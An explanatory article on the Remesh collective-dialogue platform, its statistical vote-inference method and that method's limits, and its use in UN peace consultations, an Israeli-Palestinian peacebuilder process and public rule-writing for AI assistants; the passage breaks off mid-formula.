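# Andrew Konya's collective response method: Remesh in peacebuilding and AI alignment

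## How Remesh estimates what a group agrees on

Remesh is an online platform where a moderator asks hundreds of people an open question at once. They answer in their own words and vote on a few of each other's answers, and a statistical model then estimates what share of the whole group agrees with each answer. Andrew Konya, a physicist by training, co-founded the company that runs Remesh and has co-written much of the research on its method. Businesses use Remesh in place of focus groups and surveys. The United Nations has used it since 2020 to consult people in conflict zones, and Konya has since used it to draft public rules for AI systems. All of these uses depend on the estimates being roughly right.

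### Origins

The project began in early 2013 at HacKSU, a student hackathon, when Konya was a doctoral student at Kent State University in Ohio. The GovLab (2014), a governance research group that hosted an online demonstration before the public launch, named the founders as Konya and Aaron Slodov, an engineering student at Case Western Reserve University who had worked at Google. Their stated aim was to let any group, up to a whole nation, "speak with one voice". Kent State's 2020 profile, *Alumnus Who Aimed to Solve Major Problem Raises $25 Million*, traces the idea to Konya's conversations with friends on both sides of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, which led him to conclude that ordinary citizens had no clear voice in negotiations.

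Konya stepped down as Remesh's chief executive in April 2023, according to *Andrew Konya*, a profile page on me.sh. Remesh's staff page, *Our people*, lists him as co-founder and chief scientist and Gary Ellis as co-founder and chief executive. It does not list Slodov.

### One round

Ovadya (2023), in *'Generative CI' through Collective Response Systems*, defined the general procedure, which he calls a collective response process. Everyone may respond to a prompt, everyone evaluates some of the responses, and the system distills the evaluations into something the group can read. (Aviv Ovadya, a technology policy researcher, has also written papers with Konya.)

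*Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (Konya, Turan and colleagues, 2023) describes the process on Remesh. The moderator sends a question and each participant types one answer. The platform then prompts participants to vote on other people's answers in two ways. In an agreement vote, they see one answer and mark whether they agree. In a pair-choice vote, they see two answers and pick the one they prefer. The platform prompts equal numbers of each vote and draws the answers at random, so an early popular answer gets no more exposure than an obscure one. It then predicts all the votes that participants did not cast, a step known as elicitation inference.

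The moderator sees the percentage of participants who agree with each answer, both for the whole group and for each known segment, such as an age group or region, along with the common topics and a short list of representative answers. Participants see the short list, their own answer, and the percentage who agree with each. All this takes a few minutes. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) also describes a slower variant in which people take part at their own pace, vote on earlier participants' answers, and never see how the group judged their own answers.

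In a collective dialogue, which the UN calls a digital dialogue, a moderator runs a series of such rounds with polls and pieces of information in between. Konya and colleagues say a typical one lasts about an hour and has around 30 rounds. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) gives 15 to 60 minutes and about ten rounds, which fits better with rounds of a few minutes each. The repetition matters because a single round collects only gut opinions, as Ovadya concedes, while later questions can at least build on earlier answers.

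Polis and All Our Ideas, two platforms from the same period, each use only one kind of vote. All Our Ideas asks people to choose between two answers at a time, which produces a ranking but can't distinguish someone who likes every answer from someone who dislikes them all. Polis, which Taiwan's government used to develop rules for Uber, asks people whether they agree with each answer. This measures absolute support but doesn't show which of two endorsed answers a person prefers. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025), an outside review of such tools, points out that Polis also derives its groups from the votes, whereas Remesh uses demographic groups that the organizers define beforehand.

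### Filling in the missing votes

Suppose 500 people each write one answer. A full table of who agrees with what would have 500 × 500 = 250,000 cells. If each person casts 15 votes, the platform collects 7,500 data points. Half of those are pair choices, so only about 3,750 cells, or 1.5% of the table, contain an agreement vote. Each answer gets seven or eight agreement votes. A simple percentage of those votes would have a standard error of about 18 points for an evenly divided answer, which is too large to tell 45% from 60%.

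Estimation is possible because people who agree on one matter tend to agree on others. A table of 250,000 opinions therefore contains far fewer than 250,000 independent facts. If five underlying attitudes explained every opinion, about 5,000 numbers would determine the whole table, five for each person and five for each answer.

Bilich, Masood and colleagues (2023), in *Faster Peace via Inclusivity*, a paper they wrote in 2019, built an early version of the model on this idea. It gives each person $i$ and answer $j$ a number $m_{ij}$ for how much the person likes the answer. The logistic function $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at $x=0$, turns liking into probability. Person $i$ agrees with answer $j$ with probability $\sigma(m_{ij}+b_i)$, where $b_i$ is an offset for that person, in effect a general readiness to say yes. The same person prefers answer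 $j$ to answer $k$ with probability $\sigma(m_{ij}-m_{ik})$; here the offset cancels out. Multiplying over all the votes cast gives the likelihood of a table $M$ of likings:

$$p(\text{votes}\mid M)=\prod_{\text{agree}}\sigma(m_{ij}+b_i)\prod_{\text{disagree}}\bigl(1-\sigma(m_{ij}+b_i)\bigr)\prod_{j\text{ over }k}\sigma(m_{ij}-m_{ik})$$

This formula alone lets the empty cells take any value, so the model also limits the table's nuclear norm, $\|M\|_*<\tau$. The nuclear norm is the sum of the table's singular values, each of which measures the strength of one independent pattern in the table. The norm is much smaller when everyone follows a few shared patterns than when 500 people hold 500 unrelated sets of opinions.

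In an invented example of this limit, five people vote on four answers to a question about traffic in their town, and one vote is missing.

| | Close the center to cars | Add bus lanes | Build a parking garage | Widen the cycle paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | agree | agree | disagree | ? |
| Ben | agree | agree | disagree | agree |
| Cleo | agree | agree | disagree | agree |
| Dev | disagree | disagree | agree | disagree |
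| Eli | disagree | disagree | agree | disagree |

Suppose, ignoring the offsets, that every liking is +2 for an agreement and −2 for a disagreement. If Ana's missing cell is +2, one pattern (or its mirror image) describes all five people, and the nuclear norm is 8.9. If the cell is −2, a second pattern is needed just to describe Ana, and the norm rises to 11.6. A limit of 10 would allow only the first table. A sensible guess is therefore that Ana agrees, with probability $\sigma(2)=0.88$. Averaging the probabilities for all five people gives 58% agreement with the cycle paths, compared with 50% among the four who voted.

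### How accurate the estimates are

Bilich and colleagues tested the model on about 110 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They asked the workers mild questions about what they liked to do in their free time, what the most important political issue would be in five years, and how Amazon could improve the site. Each question received an average of 136 answers and about 3,000 votes in four minutes. The team held back some of the agreement votes, fitted the model to the rest, and tested how well it predicted the missing votes. Accuracy rose with the number of votes per person and leveled off at 70–80% once each person had cast around 15 votes.

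That score is hard to interpret because the paper does not give a base rate. If the workers agreed with 70% of what they saw, a rule that always predicts agreement would also score 70%.

The estimates for the whole group looked much more precise. At 15 votes per person, the model's calculated uncertainty about the percentage agreeing with an answer was 1.5 points either way, at one standard deviation. The team calculated this with a shortcut called stochastic weight averaging, which treats the model's states during further training as a sample of the plausible tables. It ran in about 10 seconds, while the standard method, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, took more than 20 minutes, too long for a moderator to wait between questions. The two methods' uncertainty estimates differed by only about 0.2 points at 15 votes per person, but with fewer than two votes per person the shortcut greatly underestimated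 the uncertainty.

This first model ignores the meaning of answers, so it treats "more jobs" and "create employment" as unrelated until the votes show otherwise. *Elicitation Inference Optimization for Multi-Principal-Agent Alignment* (Konya, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) introduced a successor, STUMP, which combines a large language model with the older approach's latent factors (underlying attitudes). Votes on one answer can then inform predictions about others with a similar meaning, including answers from other dialogues and in other languages.

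Konya and colleagues claim that the number of votes needed per person stays constant as the group and the pool of answers grow. With 500 people, 500 answers and 15 votes each, every vote accounts for about 33 cells of the table. With 5,000 people and 5,000 answers, it would account for about 333. In another abstract of the paper, they wrote that this efficiency "grows boundlessly". Each new participant adds votes as well as an answer, so the number of votes per answer need not fall, which makes the claim less surprising. The claim concerns the number of votes needed, not accuracy. Revel and Pénigaud give a reported accuracy of 75 to 80% for STUMP, which would leave one inferred vote in four or five wrong. All these figures come from Remesh staff and their co-authors.

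The model gets a quarter of the votes wrong, but its estimate of the total has a margin of error of only 1.5 points because mistakes in opposite directions cancel. If 60 people predicted to agree actually disagree, and 60 predicted to disagree actually agree, then 120 predictions are wrong but the total is correct. The model also adds up probabilities instead of yes-or-no guesses, so the total is right on average if the probabilities are accurate, meaning that people given a 70% chance of agreeing do agree 70% of the time. If the model leans to one side, the mistakes add up instead of canceling, and the margin of error doesn't reflect this because its calculation assumes that the model describes opinion correctly. Nobody checked the margin against the true total, which would have required every worker to vote on every answer.

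The figure also doesn't cover the difference between the people in the dialogue and the rest of their country, so a diplomat would be wrong to read "64%, give or take 1.5" as a finding about a nation. Even a perfect random sample of 500 would add a standard error of about 2.2 points on an evenly divided question. People who accept an invitation to an online discussion are not a random sample, and no formula based on their votes alone can estimate how far they differ from everyone else. Bilich and colleagues themselves put unrepresentative data first among the method's risks.

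### Agreement across groups

An overall percentage can hide a split between groups. If a dialogue has 90 members of group A and 10 of group B, and everyone in A but only 2 people in B agree with a statement, overall agreement is 92%, while max-min agreement, the level in the group that agrees least, is 20%. Ranking statements by this measure, or by others that reward support across groups that usually disagree, is called bridging-based ranking. Polis multiplies the levels of support in its clusters, and the social network X uses another variant to choose its Community Notes, which are fact checks written by users.

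Revel and Pénigaud use American parties to illustrate a problem with this measure. Suppose 80% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans approve of one statement, and 30% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans approve of another. The second ranks higher because its lowest approval in either party is 30%, compared with 10% for the first, even though roughly two-thirds of each party withhold approval. In their more extreme case, each party is unanimous on its own separate list of issues, and a view that one Democrat happens to share with one Republican counts as "bridging". A high rank therefore means little unless the level of agreement is reported with it, because a top statement may have 70% approval in the least favorable group, which is common ground, or 30%, which is only higher than the alternatives.

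Max-min agreement also relies on the part of the data with the fewest votes. If the 100 people in the first example write 100 answers and cast 15 votes each, the ten members of group B cast about 75 agreement votes in total, less than one per answer. Group B's 20% would be almost entirely inferred. A single wrongly inferred vote would move it by 10 points, and ten people are too few for such mistakes to cancel out reliably.

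The mistakes may also favor large groups. A separate opinion pattern shared by $s$ people adds to the nuclear norm roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{s}$, while the number of votes it helps explain is proportional to $s$. A pattern that 90 people share therefore adds about three times as much to the norm as one that 10 share, but explains nine times as many votes. When the norm is tightly limited, the model will tend to fit large groups first and treat members of small ones as variations on them. Group B's inferred votes would then drift toward group A's, making a statement look more unifying than it is. The size of this effect on Remesh is still unknown, because Bilich and colleagues measured accuracy over all participants together.

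As a safeguard, Remesh chooses its short list of representative answers so that every participant prefers at least one of them to nearly all the other answers. Konya and colleagues say this keeps strongly held minority views visible, but most of the preferences used to choose the list are also inferred.

### Choosing statements from incomplete votes

Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, provides one definition of a fair short list. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, 2022) treats choosing $k$ statements as electing a committee. If 51% of people like one set of statements and 49% like another, a list of the most popular statements includes nothing the 49% like. A better list satisfies justified representation: in any group of at least $n/k$ of the $n$ participants who all agree with some common statement, at least one person must agree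 with something on the list. With 500 participants and five places, this guarantee covers a like-minded group of 100 but not one of 50.

Their main result applies to Remesh's way of collecting votes, which draws answers at random without regard to earlier votes. They call this a non-adaptive method and prove that no such method can reliably guarantee justified representation in the worst case without an impractical number of queries, at least on the order of $m^{11}$ for $m$ statements. To see why, suppose half the participants agree only with statement 1, and the other half agree with both 2 and 3. All three have 50% support, and a fair list of two must include statement 1. Only people who voted on two of the three can reveal which statements share supporters. Without them, the statements look identical, and a random pick of two leaves out statement 1 one time in three. In the 500-person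 dialogue above, for about nine in ten pairs of answers, no participant would have cast an agreement vote on both.

An adaptive method shows newcomers the statements that look promising based on earlier votes. For a list of fixed length, the number of queries it needs grows only slightly faster than $m$, and the version that Halpern and colleagues tested gave representative results on data from Polis and Reddit. However, early voters influence what later ones see, which Remesh's random draw avoids. In *Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots*, Lindeboom, Grossi and colleagues (2025) found a similar advantage for adaptive methods when the goal is a list on which as many people as possible approve of at least one statement. Finding such a list takes on the order of $m^2$ queries without adaptation and close to $m$ with it.

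These proofs cover the worst case, in which an adversary has arranged opinions to defeat the system. Remesh assumes that real opinions are more predictable, so that it can infer the missing votes from shared attitudes and the wording of the answers. That assumption is reasonable, and Lindeboom and colleagues' algorithms did considerably better on Polis data than their proofs guarantee, even when some votes were wrong. However, they modeled the wrong votes as random errors, whereas a prediction model that misjudges a small group will repeatedly misjudge it in the same direction.

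The choice of ranking rule also matters. Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, compared several rules on real Remesh data and found that none was best on every democratic criterion. Rules with a representation requirement represented participants much better and still covered a reasonable range of opinion. For lists of up to about five answers, their own rule gave the best compromise between representation and diversity. It aims to select answers that each represent about the same number of people, and it avoids near-duplicates. A representation requirement can also be combined with bridging. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025) picks the highest-scoring list among those that satisfy justified representation, and the score can be a bridging one. Remesh could easily adopt such a rule, since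 it needs only the completed table of votes, but the guarantee of representation would apply to the votes in that table, most of which are predicted rather than cast by participants.

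## Consultations in Yemen, Libya and Iraq, and among Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

Peace talks usually include the leaders who can stop the fighting but leave out most of the people who must live with the result. IPI Global Observatory's *Adapting Peacemaking to Conflict in the Digital Age* (2025) lists women, young people and displaced communities as excluded groups. Mediators consult people outside the talks to learn which terms the public would accept. They also hope that an agreement with wider support will last longer.

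### Yemen

On 8 and 9 June 2020, the office of Martin Griffiths, then the UN envoy for Yemen, put questions to more than 500 Yemenis during three hours of live online discussion. No active UN mediation had used the technology before. The office found participants through 15 partner organizations, mostly NGOs, which approached political parties, women's networks, youth groups, the media and civil society. According to the office's announcement, *UN Special Envoy's office for Yemen concludes first online mass consultations* (OSESGY, 2020), most participants worked with civil society organizations, nearly 60% were under 41, and 30–35% were women. Only 57% lived in Yemen, mainly in Sana'a, Aden and Taiz.

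The questions covered a nationwide ceasefire, the political process, and humanitarian and economic relief, including the response to COVID-19. Of the participants, 99% agreed that paying civil servants' salaries was important and urgent, and 76% ranked it first among the proposed relief measures. Ninety-five percent agreed that an effective response to the pandemic required a ceasefire, and 85% called new peace talks important and urgent.

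Most of these figures could have come from an ordinary poll. The 62% agreement that "Yemen is suffering from two viruses: the war and Corona" looks most like a vote on a participant's own words. Muna Luqman, one of two participants interviewed in OSESGY's *Cutting-Edge Tech in the Service of Inclusive Peace in Yemen*, liked the consultation. But although she types fast, she couldn't answer most of the open questions, which set Remesh apart from a survey, before the next one appeared. She also thought the participants were "very representative", but she co-founded the Women Solidarity Network, one of the organizations that helped to recruit them.

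Griffiths acknowledged that the consultation had limited reach and promised to use it in his proposals. Luqman was less hopeful. Salaries, the participants' top priority, were still unpaid when she spoke, and she said Yemenis did not feel that anybody was really listening.

### Libya

UNSMIL, the UN mission in Libya, held its first digital dialogue on 16 October 2020. About 1,000 people aged 18 to 30, from all regions of Libya and from abroad, took part for two hours. UNSMIL gave no percentages, but reported that the vast majority saw no military solution and that participants considered foreign intervention the main driver of the conflict. They overwhelmingly supported an international audit of the central bank, and most wanted elections as soon as possible. "War" was the most common answer when participants were asked what would happen if current efforts failed.

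Stephanie Williams, the mission's acting head, held another dialogue with 1,000 Libyans in January 2021, while a UN-backed political forum was working out how to form an interim government. UNSMIL's *ASRSG Williams conducts digital dialogue with 1000 Libyans* (2021) reported that 76% favored holding national elections on 24 December 2021 and 69% wanted a single interim executive until then. Libya Herald's *Libyans fear obstructive status quo, want elections, end of transition* (2021) noted that the mission's summary contained no criticism of the UN, which Libyans often attacked fiercely on social media. The mission may have left the criticism out, or people who accept a UN invitation may think better of the UN than others do. Outsiders can't tell which from the summary because it doesn't include the answers themselves.

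### Did the dialogues influence the talks?

Konya and colleagues present the Libyan dialogues as part of the effort to end the fighting. They write that Williams used the dialogues to learn what the public wanted while military delegates from both sides negotiated, and that the delegates reached a ceasefire a week after the first dialogue. EnterpriseAM, a business news outlet, went further and reported that the UN took the responses to the ceasefire talks as "the mass opinion of the public".

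The dates give this little support. UNSMIL (2020) had announced the resumption of military and political talks on 10 October, six days before the dialogue. The military delegates were in their fourth round by 21 October and signed the ceasefire on 23 October. UNSMIL said the dialogue was meant to gather views for its Youth Track, a separate set of meetings that began on 18 October, and that the results would also inform the other tracks. It promised to put the recommendations of the 40 Youth Track members on the political forum's agenda. At their first virtual meeting, which UNSMIL (2020) dated to 26 October, the forum's members heard proposals from consultations with women, young people and others. The dialogue's results could plausibly have reached Libyan politicians this way, but the forum first met three days after the ceasefire.

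In an interview in *Peace in the digital age* (2025), a magazine issue from the Catalan peace institute ICIP, Williams describes the dialogues as a response to disinformation and doesn't credit them with the ceasefire either. Foreign-backed campaigns were spreading false stories about the UN's mediation, and she decided the mission had to be far more open. She recalls that five sessions in five months, mostly with young people, helped her rebut claims such as the one that elections were "just a Muslim Brotherhood thing".

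Helena Puig Larrauri, an adviser to the UN on digital mediation, claims in her introduction to the same issue that the results put pressure on politicians. Wählisch and Kufus (2025), in *Leveraging AI in peace processes*, more cautiously call the published results a "potential pressure point". They add that Williams took the findings to the negotiating parties and included them in briefings to the UN Security Council. Both writers have worked on digital dialogues, and Martin Wählisch has published with Konya. Their account is good evidence that the results reached people in power, but they don't identify any position that a party changed in response. The demand with the clearest support had no visible effect, since Libya did not hold elections on 24 December 2021.

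Independent research on the UN dialogues is scarce and more critical. Ali Altiok, then a doctoral student at the University of Notre Dame, interviewed participants from Yemen and Libya. In a 2023 talk, *Critical Evaluation of AI-Powered Digital Dialogue Tools in Peacemaking*, he called the evidence of benefits thin. In his preliminary findings, the dialogues worsened the effects of unequal internet access, raised new privacy concerns and violated the principle of doing no harm. He also argued that such tools reproduce colonial relations between the global North and South.

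Another objection is that the talks may need something other than better information about public opinion. Hirblinger, Brummer and Kufus (2023), in *Leveraging digital methods in the quest for peaceful futures*, studied other digitally supported dialogues in the same two countries. CMI, a Finnish mediation organization with which all three have worked, ran those dialogues, so the study is not a test of Remesh. The researchers argue that parties to a conflict often disagree over values and the story of the conflict, and that more data can then deepen a deadlock. For example, a mediator with an accurate figure for public support would still have to persuade a commander who doesn't think the public should decide.

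### Iraq and the extent of UN use

Little is documented about the consultation in Iraq. In September 2021, a month before parliamentary elections, the head of the UN mission, Jeanine Hennis-Plasschaert, held a live dialogue with about 85 voters. She asked about their hopes and concerns, the changes they wanted in their communities and what they expected of candidates. UN Web TV's *Marwa's Election*, a film of under three minutes, is about one participant, a young lawyer and activist. Another UN Web TV film, *Making People's Voices Matter*, uses Iraq as one of three case studies. The UN's descriptions of the films include no findings from the dialogue.

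Konya and colleagues counted more than 50 UN uses of Remesh by 2023, and *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* reports more than 60 by 2025, including in Lebanon, Haiti, Bolivia and Bahrain. Growth seems to have slowed, though both figures are lower bounds. CMI's *Practical Guidance for Digital Inclusion* counts settings instead of dialogues and gives more than 20, including Afghanistan and Guatemala. CMI also used Remesh for its own dialogues in Sudan in 2023. The dialogues have not become larger. In *AI for Peacebuilding*, the UN's political department (DPPA) expected to raise the limit from 1,000 participants to 10,000 within the year, but CMI's guide still gives 1,000.

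### Criticisms and replies

Ahmed Baider, a journalist in Sana'a and the other Yemeni participant whom the envoy's office interviewed, had to refresh the page repeatedly to see the questions. Wählisch and Kufus reply that Remesh needs little bandwidth because it is text-based, and that the UN studied internet access before each dialogue. Organizers can also pay for participants' airtime. These measures help people with a poor connection more than those with none. CMI later tried a WhatsApp chatbot in Yemen that accepts voice messages in local dialects, and Toda Peace Institute's *AI Facilitated Youth Consultation in Yemen* (2026) reports that the chatbot reached 150 young people in 17 governorates. But in CMI's description, an AI system finds the areas of consensus by analyzing the messages. Participants don't vote on each other's answers, which is the step that measures agreement in Remesh.

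Recruitment involves a similar trade-off. Griffiths's office chose its participants through partner organizations, while the Libyan mission issued an open call. Women made up 30–35% of the group in Yemen but no more than 15% in any of the five Libyan dialogues, according to the UN's political department. Selection brought in more women, but most participants were already active in civil society. Wählisch and Kufus advise organizers to match recruitment to the purpose of each dialogue. In Libya, the project team analyzed the women's answers separately and hoped to add quotas later. Separate analysis can show what 150 women think when an average of 1,000 people would hide it, but it can't show the views of women who never joined. A precise percentage makes this easy to forget. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher quoted in The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Can AI bring peace to the Middle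 East?* (2024), warns that people already trust automated systems too much.

Participants faced real danger. Williams recalls fake Facebook pages that shamed and threatened women in the Libyan political talks, and the murder of the activist Hanan al-Barassi in Benghazi in November 2020, while the talks were under way. Baider considered anonymity the most important feature of the Yemeni consultation. Wählisch and Kufus say their dialogues collected only general demographic data and stored no phone numbers or internet addresses. But anonymity also protects people who want to wreck the process. Konya and colleagues list bots and colluding voters among the method's unsolved problems, and an open call in a country with widespread organized disinformation would have been an obvious target. CMI recommends verifying participants, which reduces their anonymity.

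The UN also decides what to ask. Baider thought it had covered the most important subjects in Yemen, while Luqman thought some more important questions were missing. Her larger complaint was that the peace process admitted only two parties, which better consultation questions could not change. Wählisch and Kufus agree that badly framed questions can undermine a dialogue, and they want peace organizations to train their own specialists. Open questions partly help because participants can raise other subjects in their answers, if they have time to type them. The process that Konya and his co-authors ran with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders in 2024 went further by giving people from each side a say in the wording of the questions.

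### Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

This process ran from April to July 2024, during the war in Gaza, in partnership with the Alliance for Middle East Peace (ALLMEP), a network of civil society peacebuilders. The war had strained relations even among these peacebuilders, and many doubted that a joint dialogue could work. Konya and six co-authors adapted a method first developed for writing AI policy, and they describe the process in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*.

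The organizers treated the participants as three sides: Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel, whom a two-sided process might have marginalized. Each side first held its own cycle, and around 100 people took part across the three. Israeli Jews went first because the first group had to take part without any reassuring results from the others, and the organizers thought the more powerful side should bear that risk.

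In these separate cycles, participants named their values, their hopes for the future and their "red lines", meaning acts they would not commit themselves or would not accept from the other side. For example, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza would not accept calls for forced displacement, and Israeli Jews had listed talk of deporting Palestinians among the things they would not do. Konya and his co-authors matched each side's top three demands with pledges from the other side, but they call the pairs only "arguably related". The Israeli Jewish group also rejected any justification of the attack of 7 October 2023, and some facilitators and stakeholders feared that this would forbid discussion of its causes. They settled on treating claims that the attack was morally right as crossing the line, while allowing explanations of what led to it.

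About 120 people then joined a cycle with all three sides. They answered questions on Remesh in Hebrew, Arabic or English, and Google Translate put every answer into the other two languages during the session. Remesh inferred the missing votes, and the team selected promising statements in two ways. The first was max-min agreement across demographic groups. With many groups, however, one wrong prediction about a small group can eliminate a good statement, so the team also used the model behind Community Notes. It approximates person $i$'s vote on statement $j$, coded as 1 for agreement and −1 for disagreement, as

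$$v_{ij}\approx c+b_i+q_j+x_i\,y_j$$

Here $c$ is the general tendency to agree, and $b_i$ is again the person's own readiness to agree. The numbers $x_i$ and $y_j$ are the slants of the person and the statement on the main line of division, and their product is large when both lean the same way. The remaining term, $q_j$, measures the part of the statement's support that its slant doesn't explain. The team looked for statements with a high $q_j$ and a slant near zero, and kept any statement that passed either test.

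A language model from OpenAI's GPT-4 series extracted the separate ideas from these statements and rewrote each one clearly, keeping the participants' own words where possible. The organizers say this took a few hours, whereas negotiating such a text can take months. Native speakers checked the drafts against the original statements. Representatives of the different sides reviewed the questions before the dialogue, the draft statements before the vote and the results after it.

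Finally, participants voted on every statement, so no votes had to be inferred. They rated their agreement on a five-point scale and ranked the statements. Because the sides had different numbers of participants, the team calculated ranking scores within each side and then averaged them to give each side equal weight. The published results were as follows.

| Statement | Addressed to | Lowest agreement on any side |
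|---|---|---|
| Immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages | World leaders | 92% |
| Recognition of both sides' trauma | World leaders | 90% |
| International fund for a long-term solution | World leaders | 93% |
| Civil society's inclusion in peace talks | World leaders | 94% |
| Global coalition to help rebuild Gaza | World leaders | 93% |
| Condemn violence and promote human dignity | Residents | 93% |
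| Demand an end to occupation and settlement expansion | Residents | 84% |
| Press governments to end hostilities and negotiate | Residents | 92% |
| Recognize both peoples' right to self-determination | Residents | 96% |
| Regional coalition against violence and extremism | Residents | 92% |

The direct vote matters because any earlier step could have misrepresented the participants. The model could have predicted votes wrongly, the translation could have changed a meaning, or the language model could have made a statement blander or sharper than its sources. Whatever the cause, a statement that people didn't support would have done badly in the final vote. But the vote couldn't catch a statement that was wrongly left out, which could happen if the model wrongly predicted that one side would reject it and both selection tests missed it.

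Participants ranked the ceasefire and hostage demand first by a wide margin, although it had slightly less agreement than three of the others. The smaller differences in the table mean little. If the three sides had been equal in size, each would have had about 40 members, and one vote would have moved a side's figure by 2.5 points.

The statement on occupation and settlements, the most politically contentious of the ten, had the lowest figure. Konya and his co-authors point out that abstract or harmless statements attract agreement more easily than concrete ones, so a method that selects for agreement will favor them. Several of the other statements, such as condemning violence, would not commit a negotiator to much. Still, 84% support on the side that agreed less is common ground on a hard question, at least among these participants.

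All of them were peacebuilders who had chosen to take part, and the paper warns against reading the results as the views of Israelis or Palestinians in general. It also lists possible translation errors and dependence on internet access as limitations. To protect the peace efforts, the organizers released only findings that had helped the joint phase and statements meant for outside audiences. They did not release separate figures for each side. The joint cycle also covered other topics, and readers can't tell how many statements failed or on which subjects the sides still disagreed. The 84% minimum therefore applies only to the published statements.

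Konya and his co-authors describe their work as a case study, and it had no controlled comparison. The study therefore can't show whether the process created agreement or revealed agreement that already existed, or whether a few well-run meetings would have produced the same list. The evidence of later effects is also limited. The team turned the five demands into a joint letter for ALLMEP's advocacy, but the paper reports no response from any government.

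For future processes, they suggest finding statements online with a diverse group, then holding the final vote among a representative sample by telephone and in person, including people in refugee camps and rural areas. A statement that passed that vote would have measured support from the public as well as from peacebuilders.

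## Two experiments in writing public rules for AI

The process that Konya and his co-authors adapted for Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders began as a way to write rules for chatbots. In May 2023 OpenAI offered grants for experiments in letting the public help decide how AI systems should behave. In its call for applications, *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), it asked for "democratic-in-spirit" processes that would complement government regulation, not replace it. It chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants and gave each $100,000. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had larger hopes. He said in November 2023 that AI could "just chat with everybody and get their actual preferences", as Perrigo recounts in *Inside OpenAI's Plan to Make AI More 'Democratic'* (2024).

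One grant went to Konya, Ovadya, Lisa Schirch of the University of Notre Dame and Colin Irwin of the University of Liverpool. They wrote guidelines for AI assistants on medical advice, wars and conflicts, and vaccines. They picked vaccines because the topic divides Americans politically.

### From answers to a policy

Each run started with a collective dialogue among 250 to 300 Americans recruited through Prolific, a website for paid study participants. They read an introduction to the topic, discussed experiences and trade-offs, and then wrote how they wanted an AI assistant to behave. The team ranked the answers by max-min agreement, which is the level of agreement in the demographic group that agreed least. GPT-4 condensed the answers into 30 to 40 draft clauses. It also helped find the answer that best supported each clause and rated the strength of that support from 0 to 1. The team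 ranked the clauses by multiplying this rating by the answer's max-min agreement, then chose 7 to 15 of them by hand.

Experts from the team's personal networks, including doctors and UN staff, then suggested revisions. A second group of 250 to 300 people commented on the new version and gave reasons for and against it. Finally, 1,000 people read the policy along with those reasons and voted on each clause and on the policy as a whole. Each run took about two weeks and cost between $9,500 and $12,000, which covers recruiting participants but not the team's work. A citizens' assembly can take months and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more.

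*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* gives examples from most stages of the process for one idea, that an assistant should rely on trustworthy medical sources, though it doesn't trace any single clause from beginning to end. In the vaccine run, a participant wrote that if a user clearly meant to base a health decision on the information, the AI should prioritize such sources and stress the importance of consulting a professional. Estimated agreement with this answer was at least 60% in every group. GPT-4 turned it into a clause telling the AI to "provide links to reputable medical sources and peer-reviewed studies". The rating for support was 0.8, so the clause scored 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The clause left out the participant's condition about health decisions and added the links and peer review.

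Neither version defined a reputable source. In the medical run, doctors who read a similar draft pointed out that medicine has an accepted order of evidence, and the team added it as a clause. The clause ranks guidelines from medical societies first, followed by meta-analyses (which pool the results of many studies), single randomized trials, observational studies and doctors' opinions. The final vaccine policy contains the same order. Support for the clause was 73% among voters on the vaccine policy but only 64% among voters on the medical policy, the second-lowest figure for that policy's eleven clauses. It stayed in the medical policy because the final vote had no minimum level of support.

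That vote is better evidence than the estimates that led up to it. One dialogue asked how an AI should handle vaccine questions on which there is no medical consensus. An estimated 55% of participants agreed that it should rely heavily on sources like the US Centers for Disease Control, and an estimated 55% agreed that it should avoid the topic. If both estimates are right, at least 10% of participants agreed with both answers. People sometimes answer that way, but such figures could also come from a model that has too few votes per answer and pulls its estimates toward the average.

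In the final votes, all three policies had broad support.

| Policy | Overall | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Lowest of all groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 75% | 78% | 72% | 74% | 70% |
| Wars and conflicts | 81% | 85% | 79% | 77% | 75% |
| Vaccines | 78% | 87% | 76% | 72% | 72% |

The last column covers 19 groups by age, gender, religion, race, education and party. Each had at least 100 members, so a figure of 70% could be off by about nine points, and the lowest of 19 such figures will tend to be too low by chance. The choice of participants probably causes a larger error in the other direction, making support look too high. In the medical vote, 31% of participants were more excited than concerned about AI, compared with 10% of Americans in a Pew Research Center survey. Support for the policy was 87% among the excited and 54% among the concerned. Reweighting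 the votes to match Pew's proportions lowers support from 75% to about 66%. The team itself warned that the true figure could be as much as 10% lower.

The vaccine policy's 72% support among Republicans is less remarkable than it may seem, because much of the policy doesn't settle the disputed questions. Its most popular clauses are that the AI should suggest consulting a medical professional (94%) and disclose its sources (92%), while the clause on what to do without a medical consensus got 64%. As in the peacebuilding process, selecting for agreement favors the easier clauses, and the team concedes that the process can't directly handle questions without a consensus. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), a review of the ten projects, reports that every session included a small group who thought it was always wrong to stop an assistant from answering certain questions,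 but the majority outvoted them.

### Objectives from the public, rules from experts

People who judge a rule for an AI system have to predict what the rule will do. Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Alignment*, give the example of Alice, who is comparing a chatbot's possible answers to a user in a health crisis. Alice wants the user to survive, so she prefers the answer that she thinks will improve the odds. But she has no medical training and may pick the wrong one. Two people with the same wish may also pick different answers and appear to disagree about values. In symbols, if $v_h(f)$ is how much person $h$ wants a future $f$, her approval of an answer $a$ is

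$$A_h(a)=\sum_f v_h(f)\,\Delta p_h(f\mid a)$$

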